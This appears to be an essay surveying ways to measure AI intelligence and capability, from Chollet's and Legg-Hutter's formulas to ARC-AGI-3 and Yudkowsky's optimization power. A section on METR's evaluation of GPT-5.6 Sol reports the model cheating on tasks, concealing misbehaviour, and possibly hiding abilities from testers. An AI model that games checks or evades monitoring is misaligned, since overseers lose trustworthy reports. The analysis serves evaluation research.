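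Adding noise to B's signals cannot produce C's, and the reverse is also impossible. B's false alarms look just like his true ones, so a listener could avoid false alarms, as C does, only by ignoring B altogether. C is silent before a fifth of floods, just as she is on dry days, so her listener could catch every flood, as B does, only by raising an alarm every day.

Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank B and C, and two towns can disagree about which is better without either making a mistake. Over 10,000 days with 100 floods, B misses no floods and gives 495 false alarms, while C misses 20 floods and gives no false alarms. If a town considers a missed flood 100 times as bad as a false alarm, C's errors are as bad as 2,000 false alarms, so B is better for that town. If a town considers a missed flood only 10 times as bad, C's errors are as bad as 200 false alarms, so C is better.

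Compression ranks C above B, because the record of those 10,000 days takes about 208 bits with C's forecasts and about 389 with B's. The first town would still be right to prefer B. A measure based on compression never contradicts Blackwell's theorem when the theorem ranks two sources, but it also ranks sources that the theorem leaves unranked, and some decision-makers have good reason to disagree with those rankings.

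This answers the argument that a value-free measure either measures nothing or contains unstated values. Even if nothing is useful except relative to values, B can still be at least as useful as the radio relative to all of them. But the result is a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of systems and leaves others unranked. It can't give each system a number, because numbers would rank every pair.

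For general intelligence, the theorem probably leaves many pairs of systems unranked. If one system knows more about medicine and another knows more about bridges, neither can reproduce the other's signals by adding noise to its own, so the theorem doesn't rank them. To rank them, one would have to be at least as informative as the other about everything. The theorem also assumes that people can make full use of any signal without time or effort, but someone who receives a thousand pages of river data an hour before the flood probably couldn't. I suspect that value-free comparisons will mostly be between an old version of a system and a new version that is no worse at anything.

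### Efficiency in learning new skills

Prediction tests like the C-test mostly score what a system can do, however it came to be able to do it. The AI researcher François Chollet objects to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), because developers can "buy" high skill at any one task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For a system and a chosen set of tasks, which he calls its scope, the formula without most of its subscripts is

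$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left(\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G}{P + E}\right)$$

The terms are easier to follow from the inside out:

- $G$, generalisation difficulty, is how far the task goes beyond the training. Chollet takes the shortest program that solves the task and works out what fraction of it is still missing if you already have the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training perfectly.
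- $P$, priors, is the fraction of the solution that the system contains before training.
- $E$, experience, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, as a fraction of the length of the solution.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula that bring the system up to the required skill, so a learner that sometimes fails loses credit.
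- $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task $T$. Chollet calls it a "subjective threshold".
- $\omega_T$ is the value of reaching that level of skill. Avg takes the average over all the tasks in the scope.

Chollet illustrates what he means by generalisation with a system that learns that the point −0.75 on a line is labelled "false" and the point 0.15 is labelled "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if greater than zero". If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. In the C-test, the shortest program defines the right answer, whereas Chollet gives the most credit for tasks where the shortest program that fits the training examples isn't enough.

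The fraction in the formula has no term for anyone's values. Suppose two systems learn the same skill, with $G$ at 0.6 and priors of 0.1 for both. If one needs 0.2 of experience and the other needs 0.5, the first scores 2 and the second scores 1. But this compares them on one task, with a scoring rule and a threshold already set. Chollet assumes the system is trying to do well by that rule, and says he doesn't attempt to model why it should.

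Values enter openly with $\omega_T$. An evaluator uses it to count some skills for more than others, and Chollet calls the resulting set of values a "subjective frame of reference". Suppose two systems have the following efficiencies at translation and chess, with $\theta_T$ set to 1 and every curriculum successful:

| | Translation | Chess | Score if both have value 1 | Score if translation has value 3 |
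|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Second system | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The second system is more intelligent in one column and the first in the other, although neither has changed. Chollet uses $\omega_T$ to convert units, because a point in chess and a point in translation aren't the same size, but the conversion has no correct rate until someone decides how much chess is worth how much translation. He is open about this. His plain-English summary describes intelligence as turning experience and priors into "new skills at valuable tasks", and he excludes tasks with a value of zero from a system's scope.

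Measuring efficiency also requires choosing which resource to count. Chollet's formula counts information, but he lists computation, time, energy and risk as alternatives. Suppose one apprentice needs ten fruit trees to learn pruning and kills three of them, while another needs thirty and kills none. The first learns more from each tree, but the orchard's owner may well think the second is the better learner.

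The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills captures all of the intuitive notion of intelligence, though it accepts that this efficiency is one sign of it. The doubt seems right. Chollet's formula would give a score close to zero to a system that could already do everything on the first day, because it would have nothing left to generalise. This disagreement is about which ability to call intelligence, and it could arise between people who want exactly the same outcomes. Chollet himself says that his is not the "one true" definition.

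### Counting actions in ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The score is the share of tasks solved, so every task counts equally. As Hernández-Orallo points out, ARC does not use the formula, and its designers made most of the items by hand and calibrated their difficulty on people.

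The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, measures a kind of efficiency directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, released it in March 2026. It consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to find out what the controls do and how to win by experimenting. For each level, the evaluators compare the number of actions an AI system took with a baseline from people who were new to the game. Under the scoring rule used at launch, they divided the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squared the result, so a system that needed twenty actions where the baseline was ten got a quarter of the credit. Only moves in the game count as actions, and a system can compute for any length of time between them. The score is therefore more useful to an evaluator who cares about learning from few trials than to one who cares about the cost of computation.

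People can solve all of the games. The April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave a score of 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best AI system at the launch. In July the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On September 3, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported two results for GPT-6 Astra, the newest of these systems, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The gap of 37 points comes from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The foundation measured 62.7% with its Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and uses that score for comparisons. It measured 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the information available to the model as it plays. OpenAI says Astra "saturates" the test. The Next Web objected in the headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness,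 not the model* (2026).

The games have the same aim in both results, and both sides of this dispute agree that winning in fewer moves is better. They disagree about whether OpenAI's software for managing context is part of the agent or a tool given to it. A company buying the whole product may care more about 99.9%, and a researcher comparing models may care more about 62.7%. Even if they share no other values, they can agree on both numbers once they specify whether "Astra" means the model alone or the model with OpenAI's software.

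## Scoring an agent that does not share the test's goal

Unless a player is trying to win, its results in ARC-AGI-3 don't show how well it learns. Legg and Hutter's formula depends on a similar assumption, since an agent's expected reward reflects its skill only if it uses that skill to get reward. The father who loses to his daughter on purpose isn't playing for the app's points, and a machine with its own aims might not be either. An evaluator can score what such an agent achieves, or try to find out what it would achieve if it tried to score well, which is much harder.

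### An agent that seeks punishment

In the original formula, the worst an agent can do is earn nothing. Alexander and Hutter let rewards run from −1 to 1, treat the negative ones as punishments, and require the expected total in each environment to lie in the same range. They can then define the dual of an agent, which does whatever the original would do if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards:

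$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid \bar s)$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the dual of the agent $\pi$, $s$ is the history so far, and $\bar s$ is the same history with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual takes action $a$ after $s$ with the same probability that $\pi$ takes it after $\bar s$. An environment $\mu$ also has a dual, $\bar\mu$, in which an agent sees the same things but every reward has the opposite sign.

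Suppose the daughter plays sessions of ten games on two chess apps. The win app gives her opponent 0.1 points for each win and takes away 0.1 for each loss. The loss app takes away 0.1 for each win and gives 0.1 for each loss. The apps look identical, and the opponent isn't told which one it is playing on. A program that seeks reward starts by playing to win and changes its approach if winning lowers its score. On the win app, it wins nine games and loses one, so it scores 0.8. On the loss app, it wins two games before it works out that losing is rewarded, then loses the other eight and scores 0.6.

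The program's dual also starts by playing to win. On the win app, it treats its first points as punishments, so it switches to losing after two wins, just as the original did on the loss app, and ends with −0.6. On the loss app, it treats the penalties as rewards, so it keeps winning and ends with −0.8.

This exchange happens in every environment. Whatever sequence of events an agent and an environment produce, their duals produce the same sequence with the same probability, except that every reward has the opposite sign. So $V_{\bar\mu}^{\bar\pi} = -V_\mu^\pi$. Reversing an environment twice restores it, so it is also true that

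$$V_\mu^{\bar\pi} = -V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi}$$

In other words, the dual earns in any environment the negative of what the original earns in the reversed environment.

The overall score Υ weights each environment by the length of its shortest program. Alexander and Hutter use a symmetric reference machine, on which the shortest program for an environment is always exactly as long as the shortest program for its dual. Then

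$$\Upsilon(\bar\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^{\bar\pi} = -\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi} = -\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\bar\mu)} V_{\bar\mu}^{\pi} = -\Upsilon(\pi)$$

By symmetry, $K(\bar\mu)$ can replace $K(\mu)$. The final sum equals Υ(π) because the duals of all environments are the same environments in a different order.

If the two apps have a weight of ¼ each and there are no other environments, the reward-seeking program scores ¼ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.6, which is 0.35. Its dual scores ¼ × (−0.6) + ¼ × (−0.8), which is −0.35. The dual reads the board just as well as the original does and calculates just as far ahead. The two programs differ only in how they respond to the sign of the reward.

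Most programming languages aren't symmetric, but Alexander and Hutter show how to make one symmetric by requiring every program to begin with a keyword that either keeps or reverses the signs of its rewards, much like the first bit in Legg and Veness's test. Without symmetry, a machine's shortest program might give every agent a full point for doing nothing. That program could outweigh all the others and give every agent, including the dual, a positive score.

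A symmetric machine gives each goal the same weight as its opposite. An evaluator who cares more about curing a disease than about spreading it might not want this neutrality.

Agents that ignore reward score 0 on a symmetric machine. Reversing the signs doesn't change what they do, so each is its own dual. Since dual agents have opposite scores, its score must be 0. The father, for example, loses nine games out of ten whichever result the app rewards, so he earns −0.8 on the win app and 0.8 on the loss app, which cancel out. A stone would also score 0. A negative score therefore means only that an agent would have done better by the test's standard if it had ignored the rewards, not that it has less skill than a stone.

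### A true-false test with every answer wrong

Alexander and Hutter expect readers to object to negative intelligence. They reply that if the measure is about getting reward on average, an agent that is reliably punished ought to score below zero. But they also consider using the absolute value, $|\Upsilon|$, which gives the program and its dual 0.35 each.

Alexander and Hutter argue for the absolute value using a true-false test in which someone answers every question wrong. On a 20-question test, a person who guesses has about one chance in a million of getting them all wrong. The test-taker almost certainly knew the answers and either meant to get them wrong or misunderstood which box to tick. They quote a similar point from Plato's *Lesser Hippias*, where Socrates says that an ignorant person who wanted to lie would sometimes tell the truth by accident, while someone with knowledge could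 lie every time.

The absolute value would be useful to an engineer who mistakenly typed a minus sign in the code that passes rewards to a program. The mistake turns the program into its dual and lowers its score from 0.35 to −0.35. Deleting the minus sign restores the original program, so for her the absolute value is a better guide to what she has built. It also fits better with the orthogonality thesis, as Alexander and Hutter note, because it doesn't count an agent's contrary goal against its intelligence.

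A customer who can't change the program needs to know the sign of its score. A navigation system that reliably picks the slowest route may contain an excellent model of the roads, but the customer would be better off without it. Alexander and Hutter consider Υ and its absolute value equally valid measures. They describe Υ as measuring performance and the absolute value as measuring how consistently an agent pushes its reward towards either extreme.

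Even the engineer who wrote a program may have trouble telling whether its score is positive or negative. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine for which no procedure can reliably distinguish the two, and they leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem.

The true-false test is also an unusually easy case, because each question has only one wrong answer. If each question had four options, a person who guessed at random would get all 20 wrong about once in 315 attempts, so a score of zero would be much weaker evidence of knowledge. The test-taker might have avoided the right answers on purpose, or chosen the funniest option every time. Reversing the score recovers an agent's skill only if its goal is the exact opposite of the test's goal, and most goals that differ from the test's are not its opposite.

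### An agent that flips a coin

Suppose another program tosses a coin before each session to decide whether to play all ten games as the reward-seeking program would or as the dual would. On the win app it earns 0.8 or −0.6, which averages 0.1. On the loss app it earns 0.6 or −0.8, which averages −0.1. Its total is 0, so taking the absolute value still gives 0, even though the program plays skilfully in every session.

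| | Win app | Loss app | Υ | Υ without its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Its dual | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.35 | 0.35 |
| Coin flipper | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Father | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Player who always resigns | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Alexander and Hutter introduced the coin flipper in an informal argument that a dual's score should be the negative of the original's. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) turned the argument into a proof in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*. An agent in Legg and Hutter's framework has no hidden memory to store the result of a coin toss, so they construct an agent that behaves as if it remembered the result. After each action, this agent uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it is that its past moves came from the original or from the dual, and it chooses its next move as one or the other with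 those probabilities. They prove that its score is the average of the original's and the dual's.

Anyone who wants every agent that is its own dual to score 0 must therefore also accept that Υ(π̄) = −Υ(π). Alexander and colleagues motivate the score of 0 with agents that ignore rewards, for which it seems reasonable. But the coin flipper, which pays close attention to rewards, must also score 0, and giving it the same score as a stone seems much less reasonable if the aim is to measure skill.

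An evaluator could take the absolute value earlier. If she takes it on each app before adding up the results, the coin flipper gets 0.05. If she takes it after each session, before averaging, the coin flipper gets 0.35, the same as the reward seeker, which looks right. But this method also gives 0.5, the highest score in the table, to the player who resigns every game on the first move, because resigning produces an extreme total without any skill. Taking the absolute value at the end avoids giving credit for resigning, but it also cancels out the scores of the father and the coin flipper.

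Averaging over more goals doesn't help either. Alexander and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a weighted average over many environments equals performance in one specially built environment, up to a constant factor. The two apps could be combined into one that secretly tosses a coin before each session to decide whether to reward wins or losses. The reward seeker would earn 0.7 on this app, twice its Υ. So even a test with a very wide range of goals amounts to a test in a single environment, and its score still reflects skill only if the agent wants the reward.

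### What an agent would do if it tried

The father and the player who resigns both lose on purpose, but the father could easily win. Researchers call this a difference in capability, meaning what a system can do if it tries. Propensity is what a system tends to do. The father has the capability to beat his daughter but a strong propensity to lose to her.

Harding and Sharadin (2024) define capability along these lines in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapting a long-standing philosophical account of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they don't want to assume that models have intentions. In their full definition, an output counts as an attempt at a task if the aim of doing that task best explains the output. The model has the capability if its attempts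 reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions, such as a particular wording of the question.

One proposed way to check whether an output is an attempt at the task is to change the question. If a model says that 23 + 34 is 57 because it is adding, then replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" shouldn't. Suppose the user had first told the model to answer "57" to every question. The answer would still be correct, but it would stay the same when 23 became 24, so the aim of adding wouldn't explain it. An evaluator should then disregard the answer when judging whether the model can add.

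The same reasoning lets an evaluator discard wrong answers. The father's moves depend on how far ahead his daughter can see, and a weak player's wouldn't, so the aim of losing narrowly explains them better than the aim of winning. His games against her are therefore weak evidence of whether he can win. The evaluator can ask him to play a stranger instead. If he tries to win those games and usually does, he has the capability, and his losses to his daughter don't count against it.

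This works for the father because a stranger gives him no reason to lose. It would fail for an agent that wanted to look weak whenever someone was testing it, because the evaluator wouldn't know which conditions would make it try. Such an agent could make the same mistakes as one that didn't know the answers. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour doesn't always show what an output was aimed at, and that models are opaque in ways that people aren't. They suggest that evaluators may have to look at a model's internal workings. They also warn against drawing conclusions about a capability when the model tries on only a narrow range of questions, and if it never tries, their procedure gives no evidence about the capability.

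An evaluator can test whether a model can write a phishing email the same way she tests whether it can add. In both cases she has to choose a success condition, which for Harding and Sharadin means deciding what counts as doing the task successfully. They also note that the right threshold for reliable success depends on the capability. A bank may want a model to add correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000, while a regulator may worry about a model that produces hate speech even once.

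People's values can therefore affect whether they say a model "can" do something, even when they agree on the data. The bank and the regulator could avoid this by reporting how often the model succeeds when it tries, and letting each reader decide how often is enough.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

The result of a June 2026 evaluation depended heavily on whether the model was judged to be trying. The nonprofit METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI gave METR access to the model before its release, including the raw text of its reasoning.

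METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model by its 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model should complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, and a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether each has been done.

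For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then normally gets six independent runs at each task. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its usual form looks like this:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $a$ sets the chance on one-hour tasks, and $b$ sets how fast the chance falls with each doubling of task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%, which is $t = 2^{a/b}$.

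The horizon is very sensitive to results on long tasks. For example, if $a$ is 3.5 and $b$ is 1, the model succeeds on 97% of one-hour tasks and 38% of 16-hour tasks, and its horizon is 11.3 hours. If $b$ is 0.5 instead, its success rate on one-hour tasks stays the same, but it succeeds on 82% of 16-hour tasks and its horizon is 128 hours. Changing the scores of some runs on the longest tasks can therefore make the horizon many times longer.

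GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in many of its runs. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting faults in the test environment or by using methods that the task rules out, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. METR detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software for running agents. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

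| Treatment of runs that broke the rules | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates range from 11.3 hours to 270 hours, a factor of about 24. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

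METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so both higher estimates rely on extending the curve well beyond the data. The intervals for the 11.3-hour and 71-hour estimates overlap between 13 and 40 hours. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because excluding the runs that broke the rules left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

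A 24-fold difference in hours also doesn't mean a 24-fold difference in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR's three estimates all lie above this range, so his result gives no reason to dismiss the gap between them, but it does show that hours are a poor measure of the gap's size.

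### Choosing between 11, 71 and 270 hours

Suppose a model attempts a 12-hour task six times. It solves the task once within the rules and fails once within the rules. In the other four attempts it breaks the rules, and the checking program accepts the results. The model's success rate is 17% if those four attempts count as failures, 50% if the evaluator leaves them out and 83% if they count as successes.

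METR's standard method counts runs that break the rules as failures. This suits anyone who wants to know what they would get from the model, because the rules are part of the task. A company that asks for a working program and receives one that only passes its checks hasn't received what it asked for, even if the model could have written a working one. Like Υ, this method scores performance by the test's own goal, and it has the same weakness. It can't distinguish a model that broke the rules because it couldn't solve the task from one that could have solved it but took a shortcut. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities could seriously underestimate the second model by treating it like the first.

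Counting the runs as successes has the advantage that an evaluator only needs to know whether the checking program accepted the result, and doesn't have to judge what the model was doing. Legg and Hutter's formula would treat these runs the same way if the environment were METR's test software with all its faults, because it counts whatever reward the environment gives and has no term for cheating. To say that a run broke the rules, an evaluator has to consider what the test's designers meant to reward as well as what their software rewarded.

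There is also a case for giving credit for the skill involved. Finding a fault in unfamiliar software can be difficult, and a security team might want to know what a model could do if it ignored every rule. But 270 hours is a poor measure of this skill, because the human times in METR's data come from people who were trying to do the tasks. They measure how long it takes to solve a task, not how long it takes to get round it. If a person needs 12 hours to write a program but could find a fault in the checking software in 20 minutes, a model that finds the fault has done a 20-minute task, and counting it as a 12-hour success inflates the horizon.

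Leaving out the runs in which the model broke the rules is closest to Harding and Sharadin's account. If the model wasn't trying to solve the task as set, its run is no evidence about whether it could have solved it. Leaving these runs out would be fair if the model broke the rules at random. But the remaining runs would make it look too capable if it broke them mostly when it was stuck, and less capable than it is if it took shortcuts on tasks it could easily have solved. METR's results don't show which happened, and Harding and Sharadin's warning about a narrow range of attempts applies to the long tasks for which METR had no data left.

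METR's standard method seems the most defensible way to produce a single headline figure, because the result at least describes something a user could rely on under similar conditions. The figure shouldn't be read as the limit of what the model can do. Evaluators would learn more about that limit by repairing the faults, stating the rules more clearly and running the tests again. METR believes that a task's instructions and exact wording can influence how often a model breaks the rules, so clearer wording might produce more real attempts at the long tasks.

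According to Transformer, OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading users' instructions too permissively. If OpenAI is right, the model is like a contractor who wants to finish the job and treats anything the client hasn't forbidden as allowed. It is less like the father, who understands what the app rewards and doesn't want it. Some of the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours would then come from how clearly the task instructions were written, and not from the model having a different goal.

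METR based its conclusion about risk on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, not on any of the three figures. It concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing systems and wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says that it didn't change any conclusions as a result, but also that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

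### What a system tends to do

An evaluator can learn about a model from its tendency to break rules, even when that tendency makes the model's capability harder to measure. METR lists cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the model's undesirable propensities. Propensities are harder than capabilities to describe without values, because somebody has to decide which of them are undesirable.

Transformer reports that OpenAI took real coding tasks from its employees and counted how often GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This happened in about one task in 400, more often than with the previous model, GPT-5.5. Whether an action counts depends on what users object to and who is considered reasonable. Two companies could agree on everything the model did and still report different rates if one cared less about where its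 data went.

Propensities also affect how far evaluators can trust capability measurements. A model that recognised tests and hid its abilities would get low scores that evaluators could mistake for a lack of ability. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, another group with early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. This could mean that it noticed tests less often, or noticed them and didn't mention it. METR, which could read the model's raw reasoning, found that it reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation.

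For this reason METR found the open rule-breaking somewhat reassuring. If OpenAI's monitoring catches cheating, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR says it could become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learnt to avoid detection. This is a sensible reading of the evidence from one model, but it makes propensities difficult to test, since a low rate of observed misbehaviour could mean either that a model behaves well or that it hides its misbehaviour. METR says that telling these apart would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which conventional pre-release tests don't provide.

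On November 20, METR published new evaluations of skills that matter for AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff found none of them useful.

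A task like this has no checking program for a model to exploit, so evaluators no longer have to decide what to do with runs that exploited one. They rely on the opinion of METR's staff instead. A model could still fail because it wasn't trying, or because its idea of a useful evaluation differed from the staff's.

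## Scoring an agent by its own goals

The father got one point out of ten from the chess app and nine out of ten by his own standard. An evaluator could measure his skill by that standard, and score every other agent by its own goals. She wouldn't have to choose goals for anyone, and an agent that wanted something other than the test's reward wouldn't lose credit for it.

Sternberg's "successful intelligence" rates people by how well they get what they want from life. Under Russell's definition, which also covers machines, an agent is intelligent if its actions can be expected to achieve its aims. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, proposing that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. Daniel Bernoulli then replaced money with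 utility, meaning how much an outcome is worth to the person. In the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. One of the rules is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, but none of the rules specifies what A, B and C should be.

The two definitions differ in where the goals come from. In Sternberg's definition, people choose their own goals. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people give the machine an objective to pursue, though it may end up with an objective they didn't intend.

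### Easy goals and invented goals

A reader commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes a man who is perfectly happy watching television at home all day, and so gets everything he wants. An evaluator who scores people by how fully they achieve their goals would rank him above a surgeon who wants to save every patient and loses one in fifty. The man would also score higher than his younger self, if he used to want to be a surgeon. A score like this partly measures how modest someone's goals are.

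The difficulty gets worse if the evaluator has to work out the goals from behaviour. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that any behaviour perfectly maximises some utility function. One such function gives 1 to every history in which the agent does exactly what this agent does, and 0 to every other history. By this standard, a stone perfectly achieves its goal by lying still, and a chess player who gives away her queen has done exactly what she wanted. Kosoy cites Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who used similar reasoning to argue that behaviour alone can't reveal an agent's goals.

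Looking inside the agent may not settle the matter either. The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, a set of notes on a 2016 essay by Sutton, explains that Sutton asked how anyone could tell whether a system has goals. He borrowed an answer from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that having a goal depends on the relation between a system and an observer. Someone who lives in a house understands the thermostat best as trying to keep the rooms warm, while an engineer repairing it does better to think about its switch and sensor. For Sutton, a system is goal-seeking if people can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

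This uses the word "useful" again, which raises the question of whom the description is useful to. The resident and the engineer have different purposes, so they can agree on how the thermostat works but disagree about whether it has a goal. But their purposes only affect whether to describe the thermostat as having a goal. Once they agree to treat 20 degrees as its target, they can measure how well it does with a thermometer, whether or not either of them likes a warm house.

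### How rare the result was

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that gives little credit for easy goals. It requires the agent's preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best by the agent's standards. It also requires a measure over outcomes, which says how much of the total each one makes up. In the simplest case, all outcomes count equally. The evaluator finds the share $p$ of outcomes that the agent would like at least as much as the one it got, and calculates

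$$\text{optimization power} = \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

Suppose a lock has ten switches and opens in only one of their 1,024 possible positions. If a woman wants the lock open and gets it open, only 1 outcome in 1,024 is as good for her, so she scores 10 bits. If she only wants the first switch up and gets that, half of the positions are as good for her, so she scores 1 bit. If she doesn't care about the switches, she scores 0, no matter how content she is.

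The formula can compare agents that want different things because it uses only a ranking. Average utility doesn't allow this comparison because, as Yudkowsky points out in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), adding 3 to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by 5, leaves its preferences unchanged. An average of 40 for one agent is therefore neither better nor worse than an average of 8 for another.

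A ranking also leaves out how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. The second-best of three equally likely outcomes always scores about 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or hardly better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for the strength of preferences, but the resulting score depends on how bad the worst outcome would be. Adding a disaster to the list of outcomes can change the score even if the disaster has no chance of happening.

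The bigger problem is choosing the measure over outcomes. Suppose there are a million equally weighted ways to spend a day, and the television watcher prefers one of them to all the others. He scores about 20 bits, twice as much as the woman who opened the lock. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead starts from a default distribution, such as the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing. This man would probably have spent the day in front of the television anyway, so he scores close to 0. But the lock's score can also change. If the previous user leaves it open half the time, getting it open scores 1 bit instead of 10.

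The reader who described the television watcher thinks that finding the right default is "the entire problem". To say that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley, you already have to know a lot about how hard different results are to bring about, and that is close to what the score was supposed to measure. Even with a sensible default, the score doesn't distinguish a difficult action from a lucky position. The same reader imagines two buttons that are equally easy to press, one that produces the best world the agent can conceive of and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first earns far more bits.

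Yudkowsky's formula needs a measure over outcomes to determine how surprising each one is, and someone has to choose that measure, just as someone has to choose Legg and Hutter's reference machine. The measure isn't a value, any more than a view about which games are likely is. The formula still ranks outcomes by the agent's own preferences, and two evaluators who want all the same things could disagree about whether opening the lock scores 10 bits or 1.

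Yudkowsky deliberately measures surprise against chance, not against what people find difficult. People give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee could never find it. He thinks this is one reason people keep saying AI has made no progress.

Rare outcomes aren't always hard to reach. A reader named Toby gave a counterexample in the discussion of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. One program has to output ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ, and another has to output ten million that play as a pleasant song. Only two strings solve the first problem, all zeros and all ones, so solving it scores 9,999,999 bits. Many more strings make a pleasant song, so the song scores lower, but a beginner could write the first program in a line or two. Yudkowsky replied that the first problem would be harder for someone who could only guess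 and be told "right" or "wrong". It seems easy because people see the pattern immediately. That is a fair defence of the formula as a measure of improbability, but it also shows that a high score needn't reflect much intelligence.

### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimization across many domains, not optimization power alone. MIRI shortens this to optimization power divided by resources used. He includes resources because natural selection produced eyes and wings but needed billions of years to do it. He thinks human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments would produce far better designs than biology has.

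Dividing bits by operations doesn't work very well, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he suspects that the second is much better designed. A comparison with random guessing supports him. A 40-bit target is about one in a trillion possible outcomes, so a program that guessed at random, using one operation per guess, would need about a trillion operations to hit it. The first mind may therefore be no better than guesswork. Reaching 80 bits by random guessing would take about a trillion trillion operations, but the second mind needed only two trillion.

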